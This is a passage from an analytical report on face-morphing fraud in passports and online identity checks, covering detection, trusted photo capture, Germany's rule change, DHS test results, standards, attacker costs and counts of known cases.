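| Renewal | The applicant's old photos come first, with very high scores | Old photos of either person, or of both, come first, with high but reduced scores |
| First passport | No close match | If the other person is in the database, their old photos come first, with high but reduced scores |

The clearest warning is probably a search that returns two different people, both with high scores. Siblings and twins could cause this with an unaltered photo, but most strangers would not. A morph on a first application can also be easier to catch this way than with a single-image detector, because the search looks for a second identity and does not depend on which software made the picture.

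A search of the agency's photo database fails if the second user has never applied in that country, which is likely when the fraud crosses borders. In a database of ten million photos, at the threshold NIST uses for one-to-one matching, an honest first-time applicant would match about 1,000 strangers. The agency must therefore set a much stricter threshold, and because morphing lowers match scores, some morphs will fall below it. On renewals, an honest applicant also scores lower against their own ten-year-old photo.

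Ngan and Grother call the results "particularly promising" for renewals but stress that the results depend heavily on the recognition software. An agency that already has the search can try it without buying a morph detector.

### Trusted capture

All of these checks begin after a suspicious photo has arrived. NIST considers prevention the better defence and recommends detection software where an agency cannot control how photos are taken. In tests, detectors miss morphs, especially those from unfamiliar generators, and people miss more. A morph that gets through can stay in use for years in the passport and may become the reference photo for the next renewal.

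Trusted capture prevents an applicant from submitting a morph because the applicant never handles the image. The second user then has to travel on a photo of the accomplice alone and rely on natural resemblance. In the campus experiment by Kramer and colleagues, people accepted 49% of morphs but only 16% of photos of the similar-looking person. At a staffed desk, trusted capture might therefore cut the fraud's chance of success by about two-thirds. The reduction would probably be larger where software checks the face.

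Ngan and Grother put the most trust in photos taken in the presence of trained staff. To spare people long journeys, an authority can certify photographers at places such as town halls and post offices, provided it trains and vets them and the photos go directly to the agency. Unstaffed booths are less secure. They must send the picture straight to the agency, protect it against tampering and detect anyone who shows the camera a mask or a screen. Phone apps can offer similar protections but give attackers more opportunities.

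### Germany's change of rules

People in Germany used to bring their own printed photos when applying for passports and identity cards. In 2020 the Bundestag passed a law to make these documents more secure, and the German government's *Effectively preventing manipulation* gives morphing as the reason. Under the law, applicants may no longer bring photos. Either a photographer sends a digital photo to the authority through a secure channel, or the authority takes the photo on its own premises under staff supervision.

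The rules took effect in May 2025 and cover passports, identity cards, electronic residence permits and travel documents for refugees and stateless people. According to heise online's *Digital photos only*, applicants can either use a terminal in the town office for 6 euros or go to a certified studio. More than 3,200 photo businesses had registered. The studio encrypts the photo and uploads it to a secure cloud, and the applicant receives a printed code that the office uses to retrieve it.

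Until 31 July 2025, offices could accept paper photos in exceptional cases, for example from someone who had bought prints in April without knowing about the change. An office that already had a terminal could take a new photo instead, but had to waive the fee so that nobody paid twice.

The dispute since then has been about money. The state-owned Federal Printing Office developed the terminals. *Passport photo fees and PointID* (2025), from the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK), puts the cost at 171 million euros over five years for about 10,000 terminals in 6,000 municipalities, or roughly 17,000 euros each. According to DIHK, the 6-euro photo fee was meant to pay for them, which would have taken 28.5 million photos. In March 2025 the interior ministry decided that municipalities could keep the fee. To close the gap, the government planned to raise the price of an identity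 card from 37 to 46 euros.

DIHK objects that everyone who needs an identity card would then subsidise the state's terminals, including people who pay a private studio for their photo. Municipalities earn money from the terminals without paying for them, so they have little reason to choose a private supplier's system. Passport photos bring in up to half the revenue of many photo shops, and DIHK expects the change to affect about 1,500 jobs. DIHK clearly has an interest in the matter, but its objection about incentives still holds. Studios also serve people who have no convenient office nearby, so losing them would make trusted capture less practical.

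Encryption protects the photo file on its way from the studio to the passport office, but it doesn't guarantee that the studio sent the picture its camera took. DIHK therefore goes too far when it writes that digital transmission ensures that no morphed photos end up on official documents. The system depends on the honesty of thousands of businesses and on the security of their computers. A photo terminal in a town office avoids that weakness, but it has to detect masks unless an employee is watching. Both methods are still much safer than accepting a printed photo from the applicant, because fraud now requires deceiving or corrupting someone else.

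Photos taken under the old rules will also remain in use for years. If Germans renewed their passports evenly over ten years, only about one in six passports would have a photo taken under the new rules by December 2026.

### Trials with uploaded photos and at borders

The United Kingdom's Home Office is testing a different approach, in which applicants still upload their own photos and software examines them. It defined one of EINSTEIN's six applications, an online service for issuing and renewing identity documents. The service checks the quality of each photo and can compare the photo with the authority's earlier records. Biometric Update's *EU research projects target face morph attacks threatening border, identity systems* describes a demonstration in which a person tries to renew a passport.

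The project combines several differential detectors in the hope that one will make up for another's weaknesses. The reported list of morphs it looks for includes those made with older warping methods and a GAN but none made with diffusion models, so it is unclear how well the service detects newer morphs. Jonathan Boyle of the University of Reading, who presented the work, said that tools to explain a differential detector's decisions "barely exist yet". An official who rejects an application may have to defend the decision in court, so the project gives staff a slider that moves between the submitted photo and a demorphed one.

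EINSTEIN reported that field tests gave its developers feedback on functionality and performance, and planned further trials for late 2026. By October it had completed pilots of all six applications, at sites including border crossings, airports and ports, according to its *News and Events* (2026). A completed pilot shows that the service can run in practice, but not how many morphs it would catch or how many honest applicants it would flag. A passport agency would need both figures before relying on the service in place of trusted capture.

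SafeTravellers, another EU project, has held pilots at land borders, seaports, airports and railways. Travellers register before the journey, so the identity check happens before they reach the border. The project is building one detector to find both the local flaws in landmark morphs and the more diffuse inconsistencies in generative ones. It is also adapting a differential detector to poor-quality pictures. The earlier check gives officers more time to investigate an alarm, but it still compares travellers with their passport photo, so a morph in the passport is still a problem.

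### When a foreign passport arrives

A country with trusted capture still has to rely on detection for passports from countries without it. It can concentrate its differential checks on passports from countries that accept applicants' own photos and on older passports from countries that have since stopped doing so. If half of 100,000 travellers needed no check and all ten morph users were in the other half, a detector that caught 72% of morphs at a 1% false-alarm rate would give about one real alarm in 70, compared with one in 140 if the gate checked everyone. Investigators would have half as many alarms to check, but nearly all of them would still involve honest travellers.

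A border officer also can't order a foreign citizen's passport office to take a new photo. If the passport contains no fingerprints and the comparison is inconclusive, the best evidence may be in the issuing country, which has the application and perhaps earlier photos of the accomplice. The German law made such enquiries easier by letting police request the data stored under a German document's serial number from the office that issued it. Previously, German authorities could not investigate further if a foreign authority supplied only that number. For a morphed passport, the data would lead police to the accomplice, who applied under their own name.

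## Morphs in online account opening

Someone who opens a bank account online photographs both their identity document and their own face, with no officer present. There is less direct evidence about morphs in this setting than at borders. Ngan and Grother list three concerns that drive morphing research: passports that several people can use at borders, fraud when authorities issue or renew documents domestically, and remote applications from people's own phones. Their NIST guidance focuses on the first two.

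### Three checks on one phone

Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, divide a remote identity check into three parts. One program uses a picture of the document to decide whether the document is genuine. Face verification software then compares the photo on the document with the customer's selfie. A third program, the liveness test, looks for signs that the camera filmed a print, a screen or a mask instead of a live person. Passive liveness software analyzes the selfie or video as it is, while active software asks the customer to perform an action such as blinking or turning their head.

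None of these programs is built to check whether the document photo shows only one person. A morph could enter the process on two kinds of document.

In the first case, a state has issued a genuine passport with a morphed photo. The second person whose face is in the morph photographs the passport and takes a selfie. All three programs correctly find that the document is real, the faces are similar and the customer is a live person. The passport office should have caught the morph. Since it didn't, the bank would need its own morph detector.

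The second is a forged or altered document with a morph printed on it. The document inspection should detect this. The other two programs can't, because a live person is present and resembles the photo.

| Check | Genuine document issued with a morph | Forged document with a morph |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Document inspection | Finds nothing wrong | Should catch it |
| Selfie comparison | Accepts both people | Accepts both people |
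| Liveness test | Finds a live person | Finds a live person |
| Signed chip | Valid | Should catch it, if the service requires a chip |
| Morph detector | Should catch it | May catch it |

An ordinary photo of the forger would match the selfie better than a morph would, so a morph helps only if the picture also has to resemble another person. Tests with ordinary forgeries are therefore a reasonable guide to the second route, because the document inspection is much the same whatever face is on the card.

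Morph detection is probably harder online than in a passport office. A single-image detector would have to work from a phone picture of a small printed photo, often under a hologram, and most detectors already lose much of their accuracy when a morph is printed and scanned. A differential detector could use the selfie as its second photo if the liveness test has confirmed that the selfie is real. But Ngan and Grother note that poor image quality alone can lower the similarity score between a passport photo and a phone selfie, so a middling score is weaker evidence of a morph than it would be at a well-lit gate.

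### What the signed chip settles

Many phones can read a passport's chip by radio. The service then takes the photo from the chip, checks the issuing state's digital signature, and compares the selfie with that photo instead of the printed one.

Checking a passport chip's signature and comparing its photo with the selfie blocks forged passports. If a forger changes only the printed page, the chip still holds the original holder's face, which doesn't match the selfie. Changing the photo on the chip invalidates its signature. Copying the chip from a real passport doesn't help, because the copy still holds the real holder's face.

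These checks do not detect a morph that was submitted with the application for the identity document. The state signed that photo, so the signature is valid, and the photo matches the second user. Reading the chip does give a morph detector a better image to analyse, because the stored photo is a digital file, although a heavily compressed one.

The protection also depends on the document. American driving licences generally have no chip with a signed photo, and neither do US passport cards, the wallet-sized alternative to the passport book. Login.gov, the US government's shared sign-in service, has more than 100 million accounts and serves 54 agencies and states, according to its *Program Roadmap* (2025). *New ID type* (2026) announced that the service planned to start accepting passport cards for remote identity checks at the end of July 2026. That helps people without a passport book,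 but Login.gov has to check those cards by their appearance or against official records.

### A different purpose from face swaps and injected video

A fraudster who uses a face swap or an injected video typically has someone else's document, perhaps stolen, and needs the camera picture to look like the person on it, whereas the second user of a morphed document can show their own face.

The accomplice in a morphing attack has usually agreed to the fraud, whereas the victim of a stolen identity doesn't know about it and may report it after discovering it. A morph may therefore add little online, because a willing accomplice could open the account with an unaltered photo and hand over the password. It is more useful where a service later asks for a new selfie, for instance to recover an account, because the second user would pass that check as well.

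I know of no way to settle from fraud figures how often anyone has tried this, for reasons that become clear below.

### The Homeland Security tests

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs the main public tests of remote identity checks, the Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR). Companies submit software, and a test facility in Maryland measures its error rates. *Inside DHS's RIVR* (Singal, 2026) describes document tests in which testers photographed genuine and counterfeit IDs with smartphones. DHS set a minimum threshold and a stricter goal for each measure, and published the results under code names.

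| Part of the check | Systems tested | Systems that met every threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selfie against document photo | 16 | 10 |
| Document inspection | 7 | 1 |
| Passive liveness test | 12 | 1 |
| Active liveness test | 6 | At least 1 |

The systems did best at face matching. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that this test used 1,632 volunteers. Five systems met all the stricter goals, but three others rejected more than half of genuine users. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that the median system made 11 times as many false matches when the impostor was demographically similar to the document holder. Only seven of the 16 systems kept these false matches to an acceptable level.

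These impostors relied on natural resemblance, so the test is weak evidence of how matchers handle morphs. The best matchers may well accept morphs as readily as weaker ones do, since years of progress on ordinary photos have hardly made leading products less vulnerable to morphs.

Document inspection, the main defence against forged documents, did worst. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that five of the seven systems accepted too many forgeries and four rejected too many genuine documents. One system rejected only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of forgeries. Another rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted more than 10% of forgeries.

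It is unclear how far these figures apply beyond the test, partly because accounts of the test material differ. Biometric Update mentions documents from Maryland and California, while *Separating Signal from Noise*, by Microblink, which took part in the test, reports more than 2,000 documents from 24 states.

The liveness phase covered "high-resolution photographs, displays, face masks, and other techniques", according to Biometric Update's *Remote Identity Validation Rally enters biometric PAD phase*. The best passive system, from Paravision, missed 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* also reports that an active system from Idemia missed 3.3% of attacks and rejected 4.8% of genuine users. It took 23 seconds per person, ten times as long as Paravision's.

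Biometric Update's accounts of the results from the three phases do not mention morphs. *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* (Kimery, 2026) reports that DHS extended the programme to AI-generated identity documents and deepfakes in September 2026. AI-generated documents are forgeries, so testing them should show more about the second route. A genuine passport with a morphed photo is neither an AI-generated document nor a deepfake of the customer, so it would need its own test.

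### Honest customers in bad light

Howard and colleagues, whose team includes a DHS researcher, measured how often liveness software turns away honest people. They photographed 634 paid volunteers on three models of smartphone and ran the pictures through nine commercial passive systems. The vendors had set their software to reject about 1% of genuine users. The benchmark allowed just under 3% on the worst of the three phones:

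| Conditions | Systems that met the benchmark | Average share of genuine users rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Office light, with staff guiding | 7 of 9 | 4% |
| Office light, with an app guiding | 4 of 9 | 8% |
| Low light, with staff guiding | 1 of 9 | 14% |

A few bad systems raise the average failure rates. For a typical system, the researchers' statistical model predicts that 1.4% of genuine users fail in office light, 2.8% with the app and 5.4% in low light. One product rejected nobody in office light but 66% of people using one phone model in low light.

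The study included no attacks, so it doesn't show how secure any of the products are. It does show a difficulty for banks, which can't control the lighting in their customers' homes. At a false rejection rate of 5.4%, a bank would turn away 540 of every 10,000 honest applicants, even before adding a morph detector that would raise false alarms of its own.

### Suspected morphs in an Australian visa app

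The most direct account of morphs in a remote check comes from a 2025 government talk, Prince's *Operational Experiences with Biometric Attack Detection*. It describes photo fraud in the app that travellers use to apply to the Australian Department of Home Affairs for an electronic travel authority, a simple kind of visa. The app records up to three pictures of the applicant's face, the passport's data page and, where available, the photo on the chip. Staff review the riskier applications and a sample of the rest.

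Most of the methods Prince lists were crude, such as taking a picture of a photo or a screen. In a smaller, more sophisticated group, the traveller's features appeared to sit in the middle of another person's head, and the same man's head was used more than once. Prince saw "clear indications of morphing technology" and signs of generative AI, but could not confirm this without the original pictures.

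These suspected morphs were in the supposedly live picture rather than in the passport, and they don't seem to have been meant to let two people share an identity. Prince suspects that in most cases of photo fraud, travel or immigration agents were submitting applications for paying clients who were not there to be photographed. Such a picture only has to match the client's own passport. The Australian cases are therefore good evidence that blended faces reach remote checks, but weak evidence that people open accounts with morphed documents. Prince does not say how many suspected morphs there were.

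### What the fraud figures count

Persona, an American company that sells identity checks, analysed more than 27 million fraudulent selfies for its report on the first half of 2026. Nearly a quarter contained AI-generated content, but most of the fraud consisted of simple presentation attacks using ordinary pictures. Among injection attacks, videos of real people were nearly three times as common as AI selfies, according to Biometric Update's *Persona’s 2026 H1 selfie fraud report*.

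These findings distinguish injected pictures from presented ones and AI-generated pictures from real ones, but they include no figure for morphs. A count of fraudulent selfies would also miss the classic morphing attack, because the second user of a morphed passport submits a genuine selfie.

Document fraud figures also don't include a separate category for morphs. The identity company Socure reported that in 2023, 63% of document fraud involved a picture of a picture, 21% a tampered headshot and 20% a selfie taken from the victim, according to Security Magazine's *“Selfie spoofing” scams are growing in popularity* (2024). A morph on a forged card would presumably count as a tampered headshot, as would any plain photo replacement. A genuine passport issued with a morphed photo would not be counted, because nobody tampered with it afterwards.

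Companies also use the word "morph" differently. Persona (2026) writes that it tends to classify AI-generated faces as "synthetic faces or face morphs", which groups wholly invented people with blends of two real ones. In September 2026, Persona and researchers at the University at Buffalo launched a Digital Taxonomy of Fraud to give the industry a common language for selfie fraud, according to *Beyond ‘deepfake’* (Singal, 2026). Shared terms could make companies' figures comparable, but for morphs they would help only if companies counted blends of two people separately and looked for them in document photos as well as selfies.

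### What the standards require

The main American rules are in NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which set technical requirements for three levels of assurance. The latest revision adds controls against injection attacks and forged media such as deepfakes. iProov (2025), which sells liveness software, interprets the second level as requiring unattended remote checks to include a liveness test and analyse the submitted media for signs of AI generation. That analysis might detect a generative morph if it covered the document photo, but a landmark morph on a genuine passport contains no AI-generated media to detect.

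Under NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements*, identity providers must run a fraud programme, monitor how well their fraud checks work, and tell the organisations that rely on them about suspected and confirmed fraud. The document recommends, but does not require, independent testing of those checks.

NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations*, a non-binding explanatory chapter, lists seven threats, including forged evidence, stolen identities and injected video, but not morphs. When the second user presents a morphed passport, the closest listed threat is identity theft, for which NIST suggests comparing faces, testing for a live person and notifying the person whose identity is in use. The second user passes the first two checks, and the notice would go to the accomplice, who has no reason to report it.

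Two other standards deal with the live picture. ISO/IEC 30107 covers how to test liveness software and report its errors, and it classifies attacks by type, from printed photos and masks to make-up. CEN/TS 18099 is a similar European specification for injection attacks. iProov announced in February 2026 that one of its products had achieved the "High" level after it blocked every injection attack that an independent laboratory tried, according to InsiderPH's *iProov sets benchmark in fight vs AI deepfakes* (2026). Passing either kind of test would not show that a system can detect a morphed document, because the second user's live picture is real. ISO's 2025 standard on morphs does address the document photo, but it measures how easily recognition software accepts morphs as a match.

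Ngan and Grother discuss one remote case, in which an applicant holds a printed morph up to the camera. If the detector raises an alarm, they suggest sending the applicant to a staffed office to finish enrolling. This assumes the applicant can reach one. A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would send 1,000 of every 100,000 honest applicants to an office, and an online-only bank would have to arrange a place for them to enroll.

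## What a morph costs an attacker and how often it is tried

Biometric Update, reporting on the May 2026 workshop, wrote that AI tools make realistic morphs "easier, cheaper and more convincing". People who expect generative models to make morphing a larger threat usually argue that morphs will take less money and skill to make and will get past more checks, so more people will try the fraud and more of them will succeed. There is decent evidence about the morphs themselves, but very little about how many people try to use them.

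### The picture was already cheap

Ngan and Grother write that the public can easily get morphing software and use it without much expertise. Both landmark and generative programs include some that are free and some that run on a phone. Science Norway's *Manipulated photos enable two people to use the same passport* opens with a blend of a footballer and the Norwegian prime minister, made with a free program. Generative models therefore can't have saved attackers much money on a crude morph.

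Generative models have reduced the skill and hours of retouching needed to make a good morph. Landmark methods leave double edges and shadows that somebody has to retouch by hand. At the May workshop, Kiran Raja of NTNU said that retouching removes these flaws only up to a point, and that diffusion models can produce morphs without them, according to Biometric Update. Davide Antonutti of the Austrian Institute of Technology said the inconsistencies in generative morphs tend to spread over the whole image, where people have trouble seeing them.

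In a talk on the Australian visa app, Prince sorted photo fraud into three levels of difficulty and put suspected morphing in the highest, which calls for specialist tools. Prince was rating the whole job of getting a false picture past the app's quality and liveness checks, which is harder than making the picture, so the rating doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that morphing is easy.

Better-looking morphs change little at an automated gate, because the strongest landmark morphs already fool leading recognition products about as often as the best generative ones do. They could matter more at the passport office, where an official looks at the photo. But cruder morphs often fooled people too. In the 2017 study by Robertson and colleagues, untrained volunteers accepted most 50/50 morphs despite their visible flaws.

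### What the rest of the fraud costs

Even with an image generator, an attacker also needs a partner who is entitled to a useful passport, looks enough like the second user and is willing to commit a crime. In written answers recorded in NIST's *International Face Performance Conference (IFPC) 2022* (2022), Matjaž Torkar of Slovenia's interior ministry described how one criminal group found partners. The group started with its paying clients, then looked for Slovenian citizens case by case and compared their faces with the clients'. Ngan and Grother add that a morph is most effective if each of the two people could plausibly claim, when challenged, to be the only person the photo depicts.

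The passport office then has to issue the document. A generative model helps only when the official looks at the photo. The accomplice must still apply with real papers, and an office that takes its own photos will not accept a submitted picture, however good it is.

Both people also risk arrest, and the accomplice's risk lasts as long as the passport does, because it carries the accomplice's name. Torkar wrote that the Slovenian police identified every owner and every user in their cases. They obtained two of the passports and matched the fingerprints on the chips to the owner's, which helped them prosecute the Slovenian citizen. The interior ministry of the German state of Saxony-Anhalt has listed forgery, causing a false official record and altering an identity document as possible charges (Landtag von Sachsen-Anhalt, *Mit „Morphing“ und auf andere Weise ge- und verfälschte Personaldokumente*,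 2020).

No published study appears to have estimated what the attack costs, so the closest available figures are the prices clients have paid. The people caught with morphed Slovenian passports had paid between 15,000 and 30,000 euros, according to Biometric Update's *Bias and morphing remain challenges in face biometrics, but measures are improving* (2022). Clients of smugglers who used ordinary forged documents have paid similar sums. In 2018 the German broadcaster DW reported a price of at least 8,000 euros. iNFOnews' *Albania police arrest 32 in counterfeit travel visa scheme* gives 10,000 pounds for one destination and up to 20,000 euros for others.

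These prices cover whole journeys, in different years and to different places, and include the smugglers' profit, so subtracting one from another would not give the price of a morph. They do suggest that the morph is a small part of the total price.

An invented example shows how little a free picture would change. Suppose a group spends 15,000 euros on each attempt, of which 200 goes on the picture, and eight attempts in ten succeed:

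| Change | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | €15,000 | 80% | €18,750 |
| The picture becomes free | €14,800 | 80% | €18,500 |
| The picture becomes more convincing | €15,000 | 90% | €16,667 |

Making the morph free cuts the cost of a successful attack by 1%, compared with 11% for making it more convincing. If generative models make this fraud more attractive, it is probably because the morphs are caught less often. A group whose morphs already worked 95% of the time could cut its cost per success by at most 5% this way.

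Two friends or relatives acting on their own have no organiser to pay and no partner to find, so the skill needed to make a good morph might be the main thing stopping them. Cheaper morphs are most likely to increase attempts in this group, whose members are also less likely than a smuggling ring's clients to turn up in a large police investigation.

### Borrowing a lookalike's passport

Someone who wants to travel under another name can use a lookalike's unaltered passport instead of a morph. This doesn't require editing an image or deceiving a passport office. People have difficulty matching unfamiliar faces, which helps with either method.

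A morph still improves an attacker's chance of passing an identity check, by an amount that depends on who or what checks the face. In the campus experiment by Kramer and colleagues, a morph roughly tripled the chance of getting past a human.

The difference is much larger with software. A gate set to an FMR of one in 10,000 turns away nearly all strangers. Even with the 11-fold rise in false matches that demographic similarity caused in the US Homeland Security tests, it would let in only about one stranger in 900. A carefully chosen lookalike would get through more often, but leading products match most good morphs to both people. The spread of automated gates has therefore probably done more to make morphs worthwhile than any improvement in making them.

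Close relatives may gain almost nothing from a morph. In NIST's 2025 slides, the pairs that leading algorithms accept as one person include Mei Ngan and her sister.

Some criminals get a genuine passport without altering a photo or resembling the person whose name they use. *International Killers Armed with Bosnian Passports*, by the Bosnian investigative journalism centre CIN, describes footage of alleged contract killers applying for passports at police stations under the stolen identities of Bosnian citizens. Taking the photo in the office would not prevent this fraud, because the photo already shows the applicant. The fraud is more likely to be exposed than morphing, because the real citizens run into trouble at borders and have every reason to complain, whereas an accomplice to morphing keeps quiet.

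Morphing is one of several frauds a criminal can choose. It suits someone who expects to go through an automated gate and can find a willing accomplice in a country that accepts applicants' own photos. Generative models do not change either condition.

### The cases on record

The oldest public case dates from 2010, four years before the paper that introduced morphing attacks to researchers. Twelve members of the Czech art group Ztohoven merged their identity photos and lived as one another, according to Vice's *German Art Activists Get Passport Using Digitally Altered Photo of Two Women*. A court dropped the criminal case because the law was unclear. One member had married under another's identity, and a spokesman said the state needed eight years to cancel the marriage.

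In the best-known case, from 2018, a member of the German art collective Peng! applied for a passport in Berlin with a photo that was an equal blend of her face and that of Federica Mogherini, then the EU's foreign policy chief. The collective wrote the software, which she said averaged the two faces. The officials raised no objection, and she received the passport. She told Vice that she had probably broken the law, but that the collective's lawyers didn't know which one.

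The interior ministry called this a one-off that did not undermine the integrity of German passports, though a law against morphing followed two years later. Peng! announced a second phase that would pair artists with migrants, but it is unclear whether anyone crossed a border that way. The stunt is good evidence that an ordinary office would issue a passport with a morph, but weak evidence of how much money and effort real fraud takes, because Mogherini had no part in it and the group never had to find a second person to use the passport.

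The Slovenian cases began in 2020, when officers caught several passengers on one flight who had morphed passports and wanted to claim asylum overseas. The passengers had already passed through automated gates, and an alert border guard caught one of them. *Face Image Morphing* (Busch, 2022) cites a Slovenian police report from September 2021 of more than 40 cases in the previous 12 months, and describes the passports as part of a professional service. Torkar confirmed that all the cases he presented were morphs.

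Much of this record is second-hand. NIST lists Torkar's 2022 talk without the slides or video it provides for most other talks, so the details come from a news report, Busch's summary and Torkar's short written answers in a question log. An Australian official asked what training the people who spotted the morphs had, but the log contains no reply.

Busch told Science Norway that the trade works much like a travel agency, with clients buying the passport and an itinerary together. The article says border inspectors around Europe have found over 1,000 passports with morphed photos, and that no one knows how many got through. The figure apparently comes from Busch. It isn't broken down by country or year.

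### A thousand cases, or hardly any

In a 2024 survey, the iMARS project asked 20 agencies in 19 countries, including passport offices, border forces and federal police, how many morphing attacks they had discovered. About half had found none and the rest had found between one and five, according to Biometric Update's *iMARS workshop reveals progress and incident growth in face image morphing*, so together they probably found no more than about 50. Some of the same agencies had recorded over a hundred cases of other kinds of photo manipulation.

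Two polls at NIST conferences produced both high and low numbers. Biometric Update reported the 2020 poll, and its *EAB examines biometric enrollment integrity protections against face morphing* (2025) reported one about the year 2024. The German government had no figure when asked in parliament, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Auswirkungen der verpflichtenden Nutzung von elektronischen Lichtbildern im Passwesen und dem PointID-System* (2026).

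| Who counted | Period | Morphs found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slovenian police | 12 months to September 2021 | More than 40 |
| Border inspectors in Europe, according to Science Norway | Until the article appeared | Over 1,000 |
| 20 agencies in the iMARS survey | Until 2024 | Half none, half one to five each |
| Audience at the 2020 conference | Previous five years | 61% said 1 to 10, 10% said 51 to 500, 15% said more than 500 |
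| 112 respondents in the later poll | 2024 | 10 said more than 200, another 6 at least 50 |
| Police and registration offices in Saxony-Anhalt | 2014 to 2019 | None known |
| German government | 2020 to March 2026 | No data |

Morphing cases probably come in clusters, which would explain part of the gap. One organised group produced dozens of cases in Slovenia, while an agency that no such group has targeted would see none. The more than 40 Slovenian cases fall outside the survey's range of one to five, so either no Slovenian agency answered or one other than the airport police did. A survey of 20 agencies can easily miss the few places with most of the cases.

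Several agencies can also count the same case. A morphed passport may appear in the figures of the country that issued it, the country that stopped the traveller and the destination country. The conference polls are especially vulnerable to double counting, because colleagues from one agency may have answered separately. Taken at face value, the 2024 answers add up to more than 2,300 incidents in one year, over twice Busch's total for Europe to date. Some respondents may have worked for companies that see online fraud, or counted every manipulated photo as a morph.

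The agencies also differ in how hard they look for morphs. People found most of the cases in the iMARS survey without software, and people miss many morphs. If an agency has found three morphs and its staff catch half of those presented, about six were presented. If staff catch one in a hundred, about 300 were. No one has measured the share that staff catch in daily work, where officers don't expect morphs and a gate often opens before any officer has looked at the photo.

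Even a country that looks carefully for morphs may not record them separately. German police file suspected photo manipulation in genuine documents under the general category of document forgery, which had 87,969 cases in 2025. Saxony-Anhalt's police have no separate category for morphing either. When they searched their files for forged German identity documents, they found 11 investigations from 2017 to 2019 that might be relevant, but warned that the result was of limited value.

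Ngan and Grother conclude that no one knows how common morphs are, and that agencies can hardly find out without detection software. They note that traditional border and immigration checks uncovered the known cases. Busch said at a 2025 workshop that it was impossible to say how common morphing attacks were. The survey is therefore poor evidence that morphing is rare, and the figure of over 1,000 is decent evidence only that it goes beyond isolated cases. Frøy Løvåsdal of Norway's police directorate worries that morphing could help people commit labour crime, modern slavery and terrorism, where even one false identity can do a lot of damage.

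### Have generative models led to more attempts?

None of these counts shows a trend. In the 2020 poll, a quarter of respondents reported more than 50 morphs over five years, and in the later poll a seventh reported at least 50 in a single year. The audiences and questions differed, so the results can't show whether morphing has become more common. The German forgery figures can't show this either. They rose from 90,799 in 2021 to 108,462 in 2022 and fell to 86,644 in 2023, and a thousand extra morphs would be undetectable among changes that large.

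No public case of a morphed passport is known to have involved a generative model. Ztohoven's photos date from before such models could produce convincing faces, and Peng! described a simple average of two faces. The published accounts of the Slovenian cases do not describe how the group made its pictures. The closest candidates are the suspected AI morphs in the Australian visa app, but those were photos that applicants were supposed to take live, not passport photos.

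The lack of confirmed cases is weaker evidence than it looks. People found most of the known morphs, and officers would be more likely to miss generative morphs because these have fewer visible flaws. Generative morphs would therefore be underrepresented among the cases found if flaws in the photo made officers suspicious, but the morphing method would hardly matter if the suspicion came from something about the traveller or the journey.

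The Slovenian group's methods suggest that finding partners limits the number of attempts more than making the pictures does. If that is typical, better software would lead to few extra attempts by organised groups. More attempts would also not necessarily mean more successes. If attempts rose by half while a third of the offices that criminals target switched to taking their own photos, the number of successes would stay the same, provided the criminals did not move to other offices. New morph generators could still increase successes, because single-image detectors often fail on morphs from an unfamiliar generator.

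To get better data, agencies would need to run detectors and investigate the alarms, as Ngan suggested for a background trial. *The iMARS Project* (Ong-de Jong, 2025), written after four years of EU-funded work, still lists measuring the importance of morphing attacks among the project's recommendations. Agencies seem open to helping, since 15 of the 19 that iMARS asked said yes or maybe to testing its software.
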